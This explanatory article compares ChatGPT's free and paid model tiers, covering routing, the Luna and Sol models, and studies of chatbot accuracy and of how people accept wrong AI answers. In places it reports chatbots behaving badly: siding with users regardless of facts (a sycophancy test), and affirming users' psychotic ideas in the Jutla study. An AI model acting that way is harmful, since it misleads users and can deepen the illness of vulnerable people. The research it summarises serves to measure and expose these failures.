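GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, was supposed to make the menu unnecessary. It became the default for both free and paying users. ETCentric's *OpenAI Announces Launch of GPT-5 Model Across All Tiers* quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5 in ChatGPT as "a system of reasoning, non-reasoning, and router models". Programmers who used GPT-5 through the API, the interface for querying a model directly, got the reasoning model. Tests through the API could therefore show better answers than a free user would have got from ChatGPT to the same questions.

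The router chose a model based on the type of question, its complexity, whether it needed tools such as web search, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". It also learned from users' behavior. When someone reached a usage limit, the router sent their questions to mini versions of the models.

A router can mistakenly send an easy question to the slow model, which wastes a minute, or a hard question to the quick model, which may give a wrong answer that the user assumes is the best GPT-5 can do. OpenAI had to fix faulty routing within days of GPT-5's launch (Fortune, 2025). Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose lab studies routers, told Fortune he believed GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of the same query to different models, though he could not confirm it.

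The router got more people to use the stronger models. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder. Most free users were therefore still getting quick answers. At the launch, Fortune (2025) had described GPT-5 as the first reasoning model that free users could try, which was nearly right, since Altman's figures suggest that only a few had already used one.

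### Why OpenAI took it away from free users

On 11 December 2025, four months after the launch, OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Their questions then went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching.

OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice", in a note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. It also told WIRED that feedback from free and Go users showed they preferred the standard chat. According to The Decoder, a person familiar with the decision gave WIRED a more commercial reason. Reasoning models could take minutes to answer a hard question, and the router had reduced the number of people who used ChatGPT each day. Gizmodo sees the change as a way to save money and thinks OpenAI was counting on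 free users not to check which model they had.

These explanations are compatible. If people dislike waiting, some will complain and others will stop coming back, and OpenAI pays for the slow answers in either case. The claim about daily use rests on one anonymous source, but it fits the "Answer now" button that OpenAI had added to let users cut the model's thinking short.

The change probably put most free users back on quick answers. They could still choose Thinking, but they had much the same choice before August 2025, and fewer than 1% of them used a reasoning model then. People seldom change a default, and a student who doesn't know that ChatGPT has a better mode has no reason to look for it.

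In March 2026, Free and Go users who selected Thinking for deeper reasoning began getting GPT-5.4 mini. Plus subscribers who selected the same option got the full GPT-5.4, a larger model.

Subscribers later lost the router too, when OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from Instant to Thinking on 14 September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Subscribers who want ChatGPT to think more about an answer now have to ask it to, although it can still switch models for safety reasons.

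### Luna for free users, Sol for subscribers

OpenAI introduced the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026 in three versions. Sol was the flagship, Terra a compromise between speed and power, and Luna the fastest. At first, free users stayed on GPT-5.5 Instant in ordinary chats. In August, Luna became the default for Free and Go users, with unlimited text chats and a Think button for harder questions. Plus and Pro subscribers got an improved Sol for both quick answers and deeper reasoning.

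Bastian wrote in The Decoder that free users had ended up with the weakest model in the family, and OpenAI replied that it was still better than their old one. Both claims are correct. Bastian's point about the Think button is perhaps more important. The button gives Luna more time but doesn't switch to a stronger model, so free users can't get OpenAI's best reasoning in a chat, however long they wait. Bastian's evidence of what can go wrong is a single data analysis that an earlier model, Instant, got completely wrong compared with its larger reasoning counterpart.

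The August change also made the free product more consistent, a benefit neither side said much about. Before it, free users who reached their limit were moved to GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, a fallback OpenAI had introduced only a month earlier. Free users now have unlimited chats on Luna, so this no longer happens for ordinary text questions. The free product is now always weaker than the paid one, but it stays equally strong throughout a conversation. Users who have learned from experience how far to trust it are therefore more likely to judge its answers correctly than when the model could change partway through.

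In October, Moon (2026), in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, reported the launch of GPT-6. According to OpenAI's release note for 7 October, Plus, Pro and business customers got GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna. On 24 November, Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, reported that OpenAI was rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for chats, with better web research and image understanding. The same day, Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, described users who were unhappy to lose the older model and considered its replacement inferior.

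OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about which version of Luna free users have. According to the October note, they have GPT-6 Luna. But OpenAI's guide to its models, updated since GPT-6.2 appeared, still lists GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go and describes GPT-6 as rolling out to paid accounts. The help page for the free tier also lists GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI may have failed to update parts of these pages, or the new Luna may have reached free users later than planned. Free users can't tell from these pages which version they have.

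The pages do agree on the division between Luna and Sol. For individual plans, it looks like this.

| Plan | Model in ordinary chats | Options for more thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Luna (GPT-5.6 or GPT-6) | Think button, which also uses Luna |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6.2 rolling out | Medium and High |
| Pro | GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6.2 rolling out | Medium, High, Extra High and GPT-6 Pro |

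Go subscribers, who were paying $8 a month in July, get the same model in ordinary chats as free users, so a paid plan does not guarantee a stronger model.

### What users can see

Subscribers have a menu of models and a control for the thinking level. The menu lists "GPT-6" without the word "Sol", and on some accounts it shows only "Latest", a label that stays the same when OpenAI switches to a new model.

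Free users see less about which model answers them than paying users do. They get Luna automatically in ordinary chats rather than selecting it. If they press the Think button, they see a box headed "Get smarter answers", which offers deeper reasoning or an upgrade to Plus. Someone who never presses it may not find out that better answers are available. ChatGPT also notifies free users when they reach a limit on tools such as image creation.

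After complaints about GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI promised to show more clearly which type of model had answered (9to5Mac, 2025). That October, it said ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active if they asked. This helps people who already suspect that the model matters, but few would think to ask while getting help with homework.

In 2026 OpenAI left two fallback models out of the model menu. GPT-5.4 mini took over when subscribers reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and GPT-5.5 Instant Mini took over from GPT-5.5 Instant. When the router moved a question from Instant to Thinking, ChatGPT did not always show the switch if the reasoning was short. OpenAI also wants the quick and slow settings of Sol to have the same tone, so that a higher setting feels like the same model taking more time. A shared tone makes the product more pleasant, but readers can't tell from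 the style how much work went into an answer.

A saved conversation can also contain answers from more than one model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing chats continued automatically on its successors. A student who resumed a revision chat started on GPT-5.1 that winter would then have had answers from two models in the same chat. If the student copied an answer into an essay or message, the text would not show which model had written it.

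The quality of a model's answers can change even when users can see the model's name. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 because users preferred faster replies, and accidentally shortened the Extended setting too. It corrected the mistake on 4 February. For more than three weeks, subscribers who had chosen Extended because they wanted more careful answers got less thinking than before, though the names of the model and the setting had not changed.

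## How often the answers are wrong, and how much the tier matters

In tests from 2025 and 2026, the share of chatbot answers with a factual error ranged from about 5% to more than a third. Much of that range comes from which questions the testers chose and what they counted as an error, so no single error rate describes ChatGPT or chatbots in general. The gap between weaker and stronger models also varies widely. On specialist facts, without web search, one small model gave fewer than a quarter as many correct answers as a large model from the same company. On OpenAI's own test of medical, legal and financial questions, its free model made errors only slightly more often than its paid one.

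### Questions about voting

The American midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several large tests of chatbots. Questions about how to vote have definite answers, and a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote. Chatbots find these questions hard because rules and deadlines differ between states and change between elections. A model that relies on its training text, or finds an old web page, may give rules or deadlines from an earlier election.

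The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned one of these tests from the firm Dewey Digital. It covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers based the wording of their questions on Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions resembled what voters type. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* by the nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026).

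In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all the questions, which also covered candidates' backgrounds and policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had a clear error or a misleading claim.

About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. This ranking doesn't match the general strength of the models, since Anthropic's larger Claude models do very well on most standard tests. For this kind of question, how often a product searches the web and which pages it uses may matter more than the model's general strength, but the published figures don't separate the effects of the search from those of the model.

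When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the replies were refusals, errors or non-answers, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Other election tests found much higher error rates. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in. ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race for one Missouri address. A full guide contains dozens of names and offices, so it has many more chances for error than an answer about a deadline. The reporters found that many of the mistakes came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-written.

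In May, the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also reported that 90% of the same answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The study covered by Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, found nearly a third of voting answers "incomplete or outdated", though an incomplete answer can still be accurate. For someone who only wants to know whether the date a chatbot gave them is right, the 13.9% figure is the most relevant of these.

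### News and false claims

The best-known study of chatbots' answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of the answers.

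In the study, Gemini's answers had significant problems of some kind 76% of the time, more than double the rate of the other products, but the EBU attributes this largely to poor sourcing. An answer that states a fact correctly but credits the wrong article counts as a problem, although it would not mislead a reader about the fact.

The broadcasters compete with chatbots for the public's attention, so they are not neutral judges, but they did report progress. According to the EBU, 37% of answers in the BBC's part of the new study had significant problems, down from 51% in a similar BBC test earlier in 2025. The companies have since replaced most of the models tested, so these figures are a poor guide to what someone would get today.

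NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found the opposite trend. Ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in reply to 35% of its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year before, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Both results can be true because NewsGuard builds its prompts around claims it already knows to be false, while the broadcasters asked ordinary questions about the news. A chatbot that starts searching the web more often could answer ordinary questions better and still repeat more of the false claims it finds there.

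A year later, chatbots did fairly well on a related task. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Caulfield told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine "would be ecstatic". Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, said that search engines were never perfectly useful or neutral either. Defenders of chatbots ask for this comparison with search engines, and here it favours chatbots. But someone who accepts every answer would still be relying on the roughly one in four that did not correctly debunk the false story.

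### What small models don't know

A difference between Claude's and ChatGPT's answers may come from the model, the search system or the instructions each company adds. Comparing models from one company on the same questions is a better way to measure how much worse a smaller model's answers are.

For the AA-Omniscience test, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis drew 6,000 questions on 42 topics from academic and industry sources. The questions are deliberately hard, so the results don't show how often a chatbot gets everyday questions wrong.

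Its main score, the Omniscience Index, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one, and gives zero for a refusal. The total runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. This is a version of the marking scheme that Kalai and colleagues recommend. With a one-point penalty, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

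Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's *accuracy*, which is the share of all questions it answers correctly, and its *hallucination rate*. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partial one. Suppose one model gets 50 out of 100 questions right, gets 45 wrong and declines 5. Its index is 5 and its hallucination rate is 90%. A second model gets 30 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 60, so its index is 20 and its hallucination rate is about 14%. The second model is safer for someone who never checks the answers because it gives fewer wrong ones, even though it also gives fewer correct ones.

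A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1%. When the company launched the test in November 2025, the three most accurate models came from xAI, OpenAI and Google, but the models with the lowest hallucination rates were Anthropic's.

Four Stanford researchers ran part of this test and several easier ones on the chatbot websites (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*). They used paid accounts and turned web search off for Claude, so the scores below show what the three Claude models could answer without looking anything up.

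| Share of answers correct on Claude's website | Haiku 4.5 (small) | Sonnet 4.6 (medium) | Opus 4.6 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 98.1% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| School science questions (ARC) | 97.4% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 93.0% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Specialist facts (AA-Omniscience) | 11.6% | 41.4% | 49.9% |

The smallest model, Haiku, helps a pupil with arithmetic as well as the largest does, but it is right less than a quarter as often on specialist facts. Someone who used it for schoolwork for a month would reasonably think it excellent, without finding out how much less it knows about obscure points of law or engineering.

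The table exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it counts refusals as not correct. Haiku answered 11.6% of the questions correctly, and the other 88.4% includes refusals as well as false answers. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Haiku 4.5, without reasoning, at a hallucination rate of 25%, one of the lowest at the time. If that rate also held for the Stanford questions, a quarter of the 88.4% would have been false answers, or about 22 in every hundred questions, and most of the other 66 would have been refusals. Such a model is often unhelpful, but it misleads people much less than its accuracy suggests.

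Part of the gap may also be due to age, since Haiku 4.5 belongs to an earlier generation than the other two. The gap also varies by company. In the same March ranking, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 56% of the questions right and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash got 54%. Knowing whether a model is small or large is therefore not enough to predict how much worse a free answer will be.

Accuracy can depend on the mode as well as the model. On Google's website, Gemini 3 Flash got 53.3% of the specialist facts right in Fast mode and 61.5% in Thinking mode. Through the API, the two settings scored almost the same, 63.1% and 63.2%, so something in the product other than the amount of reasoning may have lowered Fast mode's score on the website.

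### Luna and Sol

OpenAI's figures from August 2026 are the most direct evidence on the models that free users and subscribers got that month. When OpenAI moved free users to Luna, it released results from an internal test of financial, medical and legal prompts that needed factual detail. The test compared Luna and Sol, the subscribers' model, with the older default, GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI reported that responses with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol.

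These percentages can be turned into a comparison between Luna and Sol. If the older model made an error in a share *e* of its responses, Luna did so in 0.38 × *e* and Sol in 0.32 × *e*. Dividing one by the other removes *e*:

0.38 / 0.32 ≈ 1.19

Luna's responses therefore contained an error about 1.19 times as often as Sol's. Because OpenAI rounded its percentages, the true ratio on this test could be from about 1.15 to 1.22.

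How many extra errors this means for a free user depends on *e*, which OpenAI's announcement leaves out. The table tries three values.

| Assumed error rate of GPT-5.5 Instant | Luna | Sol | Extra faulty responses per 100 with Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| 30% | 11.4% | 9.6% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 19.0% | 16.0% | 3.0 |

Even in the worst of these cases, a free user would get three more faulty responses in a hundred. That gap is far smaller than in the earlier example of when checking is worthwhile, where the weak model was wrong four times as often as the strong one. In that example, a check was worth a minute of the user's time once more than 12.5% of answers were wrong. Under the same assumptions, the same checking habit would suit both Luna and Sol unless the older model's error rate was between about 33% and 39%, in which case checking would be worthwhile for only one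 of them.

The figures also support OpenAI in its dispute with Bastian, at least on questions like these. Moving from the old default to Luna removed about 62% of the faulty responses, while a free user who then paid for Sol would avoid only about 16% of the remaining ones. Paying subscribers, too, had used GPT-5.5 Instant for quick answers until August, so on these prompts a free user in September probably got more reliable answers than a subscriber using that mode in July.

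The gap between the two models was small on this test, but it may be larger on other tasks. OpenAI says Sol makes fewer mistakes partly because it makes better use of the sources it finds. If the models could search the web during the test, as they can in ChatGPT, the search may have hidden much of a small model's main weakness, its gaps in knowledge. The gap could be much larger when Luna tries to recall an obscure fact from memory, as it was for Haiku. Bastian's example of a serious failure was a data analysis, which takes many steps and has little in common with a request for factual detail.

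The measure is also coarse, because it counts a response with one wrong date the same as a response with three wrong doses. The ratio therefore doesn't show whether Luna's mistakes are more or less serious than Sol's. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of prompts or the amount of thinking each model did. Subscribers can turn Sol's thinking up to levels that free users can't reach, so the comparison may understate what a careful subscriber gets. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in making both models look good. It began replacing them with GPT-6 in October.

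### Health advice and mental illness

A cheaper version of a chatbot can be worse in ways that a count of factual errors would miss. In 2025 several news outlets reported on people whose psychotic symptoms appeared or worsened while they were using ChatGPT. Amandeep Jutla of Columbia University told PsyPost that in many of these reports the chatbot seemed to affirm or elaborate on the psychotic ideas, rather than push back as a person might have. Jutla and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*.

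On 28 and 29 August 2025, researchers entered 158 prompts into the ChatGPT website. Half expressed psychotic ideas, and the other half were similar in length and structure but had no psychotic content. Each prompt went to GPT-5 Auto, the paid default; GPT-4o, the previous paid default; and the free version available without an account. Clinicians then rated the 474 replies blind as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

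In the free version, the odds of an inappropriate reply were about 26 times as high for psychotic prompts as for ordinary ones. This figure compares two kinds of prompt within the free version, not the free version with the paid one. The equivalent figure for GPT-5 was about 8.5, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. Reading odds as percentages exaggerates the differences. If 2% of the replies to ordinary prompts were inappropriate, odds 26 times as high would mean about 35% for psychotic prompts, not 52%.

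When the researchers analysed each version separately, the odds ratio was about 43 for the free version, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5, with wide and overlapping margins of error. GPT-5 did not clearly outperform GPT-4o, and no version responded reliably well. According to JAMA Network's summary of the published study, people at risk of psychosis may be overrepresented among the economically disadvantaged. If so, some of the people who most need a careful reply may be among the least able to pay for the better version.

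The free version in the study was the one people used without signing in. That month, people with a free account started with GPT-5 and moved to smaller models only when they reached a limit, so the result may not apply to them. The result is also not direct evidence about Luna, which came out a year later.

Research on ordinary health questions seems to point the other way. For *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) generated 1,320 answers from three OpenAI models on 11 health topics, such as diabetes and fitness. GPT-4o represented the free tier, GPT-5.2-chat the ordinary ChatGPT of the time, and GPT-5.2-thinking the paid flagship. In half the questions, the user mentioned seeing a social media influencer do something related to the topic. The stronger models' answers were longer and more readable, but also colder in tone and, by Scherr's measure, more biased. Every model's answers were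 harder to read when the user mentioned an influencer, and none of the 1,320 answers met the reading level recommended for patients.

Scherr's study did not check whether any of the advice was correct, so its result doesn't show that free answers are better. The bias scores are also hard to interpret. They come from a small language model that estimated how well each answer fitted labels such as "religion bias" and "length bias". Answers about subjects like fitness and diabetes got an average religion-bias score of 0.65 out of 1. The answers are unlikely to have been that prejudiced, so the model was probably responding to something else in the text.

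The division into tiers is also doubtful. Scherr used GPT-4o to represent free access in March 2026, though GPT-5 had replaced it as the free default the previous August. Jutla and colleagues used the same model to represent an earlier paid version. Both choices have some basis in ChatGPT's history, but readers of a summary where the results are labelled only "free" and "paid" would not realise that GPT-4o represents opposite tiers in the two studies.

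### Test scores and the chatbot people use

Scherr's answers came through the API, as do most published test scores. Answers on a chatbot's website may differ, because the site adds its own instructions and settings and may not run exactly the same model. To measure the difference, Wang and colleagues sent identical questions, within seconds of each other, to the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the closest matching models in the API between March and May 2026. They tested seven combinations of model and mode and asked every question five times, each time in a new chat with memory and personalisation switched off.

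Across nine tests, the systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points lower on their websites than through the API (margin of error 1.2 to 5.6 points). All seven did worse on the website, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The website answers were also a little less consistent. When the researchers repeated a question, both attempts were right or both were wrong 94.8% of the time on the websites and 96.9% through the API.

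The average includes a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to side with the user regardless of the facts, on which the websites did almost 12 points worse. Without that test, the average gap is about 2.4 points. The gap on AA-Omniscience, which tests specialist facts, was about four points overall and nearly ten for Gemini's Fast mode.

These differences are large enough to affect a choice between models. Through the API, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant by just over three points across the nine tests, but on the ChatGPT website it led by only about one point. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word such as "it" refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API but 75% on the website, where GPT-5.3 Instant scored 87%. A subscriber who picked the slower GPT-5.4 Thinking because of its published scores would have waited longer for answers and benefited less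 than they would have expected from those scores.

Wang and colleagues could not find the cause of the accuracy gap between the websites and the API. When they added publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions that companies place before a conversation, the API became about as inconsistent as the websites, but the accuracy gap remained. Changing the amount of randomness or reasoning didn't close it either. Possible explanations include a slightly different model on the website or later processing of the answer, but outsiders can't inspect either one.

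Subtracting 3.4 points from every published score would be a mistake, because the researchers used only paid accounts and the gap for free users could be larger or smaller. They also turned off web search, or told the chatbot not to use it, so users whose chatbot searches the web may get better answers than either set of scores suggests. On specialist facts, the gap between website and API is far smaller than the gap between Haiku and Opus.

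The settings behind a published score can mislead users more than the website does. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 57%, when run at a reasoning level called "xhigh", according to Artificial Analysis. Free users in July had GPT-5.5 Instant, which has almost the same name but answers quickly. Someone who read that GPT-5.5 led the ranking and then saw "GPT-5.5" in the free product could easily have assumed that the free version had scored 57%.

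Even a model's full name may not identify the version someone is using. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that the versions of Luna and Sol introduced for ordinary chats in August differed from the July versions, which stayed in use in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. A free user who then looked up a July score for "GPT-5.6 Luna" would have been reading about a different version from the one answering their questions.

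## Whether people can tell a wrong answer from a right one

People who can consult a chatbot but are free to ignore it adopt most of its wrong answers, sometimes almost as readily as its right ones. They catch more mistakes when they already know something about the subject. They also become warier of a bad assistant if someone tells them afterwards which of its answers were wrong. The chatbots in the main experiments were wrong far more often than commercial ones usually are, so the results are better evidence of how people react to a wrong answer than of how much harm ordinary use does.

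### Following the chatbot's advice

Shaw and Nave tested their idea of cognitive surrender in three experiments, in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at short puzzles. The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which asks questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. People can check such an answer with a little arithmetic and no specialist knowledge.

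In the first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory worked alone and 238 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle. They could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, with a short explanation.

Participants opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones, so they did only somewhat better than someone who copies every answer.

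That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without help. People who worked alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, and a fairer measure is how much accuracy changed from that baseline. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct, a gain of 25 percentage points, and 31.5% right when it was wrong, a loss of 14 points (15 in the paper's summary).

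These averages also cover the puzzles on which people never opened the chat. Suppose they solved those as well as the group without a chatbot did, and were right whenever they rejected a wrong answer. Their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong should then have been

0.528 × 20.2% + 0.472 × 45.8% ≈ 32%

This is very close to the 31.5% that Shaw and Nave observed. It suggests that people who read a wrong answer got about 20% of the puzzles right instead of 46%, so the loss among those who consulted the chatbot may have been closer to 26 points than 14. The true effect could be smaller, because people chose when to open the chat and may have done so on the puzzles they found hardest.

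Across all three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they copied its answer 73% of the time. They rejected the answer and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time.

Having the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and confidence did not fall significantly as people received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people reported their confidence after every puzzle, and they were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. Still, the answers they felt surer of were more often correct.

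Participants who said they trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Time pressure lowered accuracy, but there was no reliable sign that it made people worse at choosing which answers to follow. Even without a deadline, people in the second experiment followed 75% of the wrong answers, compared with 80% of the right ones.

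### Bonuses and feedback

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among participants who had neither the bonus nor the feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they became more selective about which answers to follow.

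| Share of puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Average with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | about 51% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

The bonus and feedback improved results in every condition, including puzzles done without the chatbot, so much of the benefit seems to come from people working harder on the puzzles in general. The gap between getting right and wrong advice barely narrowed, from about 38 points to about 36. Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback to the same people, so their experiment cannot show which mattered more.

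The last column supports the case for relying on chatbots. This chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people with no bonus or feedback still solved more puzzles with it than without it. If *p* is the share of its answers that are right, and people behave as they did in the first experiment, they should solve 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) percent of the puzzles. This is more than the 45.8% they solved alone if *p* is above about 0.36. They would solve 69% with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, and 63% with one that was right 80% of the time.

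For people with the bonus and feedback, who solved 64.2% alone, the break-even accuracy rises to about 53%. The chatbot gave them no overall benefit in the experiment. People who do better on their own need a more accurate chatbot before following it helps them. These calculations assume that people would treat a more reliable chatbot the same way, which the experiments did not test.

### Giving up "I don't know"

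Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they would rather have left a question unanswered. Marcoccia and colleagues studied that choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the internet seldom mentions such details, so a model trained on text has little information about them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always gave a wrong answer.

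In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment using answers it had already produced. In the repeat, "I don't know" and similar replies made up 44% of responses without AI and 3% with it.

In the next experiment, participants without AI got 28% of the questions right and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. Participants with AI got 10% right and rated their confidence at 76. Those with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have accepted wrong answers from the AI to questions they could have answered correctly themselves.

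In these conditions a wrong answer carried no penalty, so people had little reason to leave a question blank once they had a suggestion. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive in the tests that lead models to guess. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore offered another group 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and gave nothing for declining to answer.

The incentive helped a little, raising accuracy with AI from 10% to 17% and making people slightly less likely to ask for advice. But they still declined only 2% of the questions, compared with 21% among people who had the same incentive and no AI. Under the payment rule, these averages imply a loss of about 38 cents over six questions for someone with AI and 8 cents for someone without it. People with AI mistakenly believed the advice and were 73.5% confident on average. Answering therefore made sense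 to them, since a guess would pay off on average at any confidence above 50%.

In a further experiment, participants saw the payment rule beside every question. Those with AI declined 8% of the questions, up from 2% without the incentive but far below the 41% declined by people without AI. The last experiment showed the advice automatically, as search engines do with AI summaries. With money at stake, people who saw the advice declined 7% of the questions and got 14% right, while people who didn't see it declined 39% and got 27% right. People with AI therefore declined questions about as rarely when the advice appeared automatically as when they had to request it.

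Marcoccia and colleagues also put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest, about the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they frequently got the others right. A participant who copied one of these models would probably have done much better than the 28% that people managed alone. Participants who copied the weak model did badly, and they never learned which model they had.

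These experiments don't show whether "I don't know" answers would decline as much with a chatbot that is usually right. The decline would do less harm in that case, since most of the answers replacing "I don't know" would be correct.

### What readers judge by

A reader who cannot check an answer can judge it only by its text. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people two answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. The better answer drew on relevant source passages. The other either drew on passages that covered only one aspect of the topic or was written by the model without any sources.

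People trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons. The other 216 included ties, because the rating scale let people trust both answers equally. Their comments show that many preferred the worse answer because it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Specific examples made an answer more convincing whether or not they were true. Several participants cared about sources for factual questions but dismissed them for matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best. When the researchers added truthful notes on each answer's sources or gaps, people chose the better answer in 165 of 300 comparisons.

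Only 21 people took part in the study, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The lower-quality answers were poorly sourced or incomplete, and not necessarily false. The study therefore shows what attracts readers to an answer, but not how often they miss errors.

The closest evidence on this comes from Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), who planted mistakes in a model's reasoning for *Critical or Compliant?*. Each of 800 online participants saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and the model's step-by-step argument about whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable. Some arguments were sound, while others left out an important step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. The researchers then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

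| Reasoning shown | Share of readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers therefore noticed about two-thirds of the contradictions and invented details. This is much better than the experiments with puzzles and films suggest, but the task was easier in two ways. The question about errors prompted readers to look for them, which a chatbot does not normally do. Readers could also check details against the picture and description in front of them, while someone who asks a chatbot when a treaty was signed has nothing to compare the date with.

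Missing steps were much harder to notice. Since 15.5% of readers reported an error where there was none, some of the 39.4% who reported one when a step was missing were probably guessing too. An incomplete argument can still read smoothly, and readers can't notice that a step is missing unless they know it should be there. This is worrying for anyone who uses a chatbot to learn an unfamiliar subject, although the participants were judging moral arguments, not explanations of facts.

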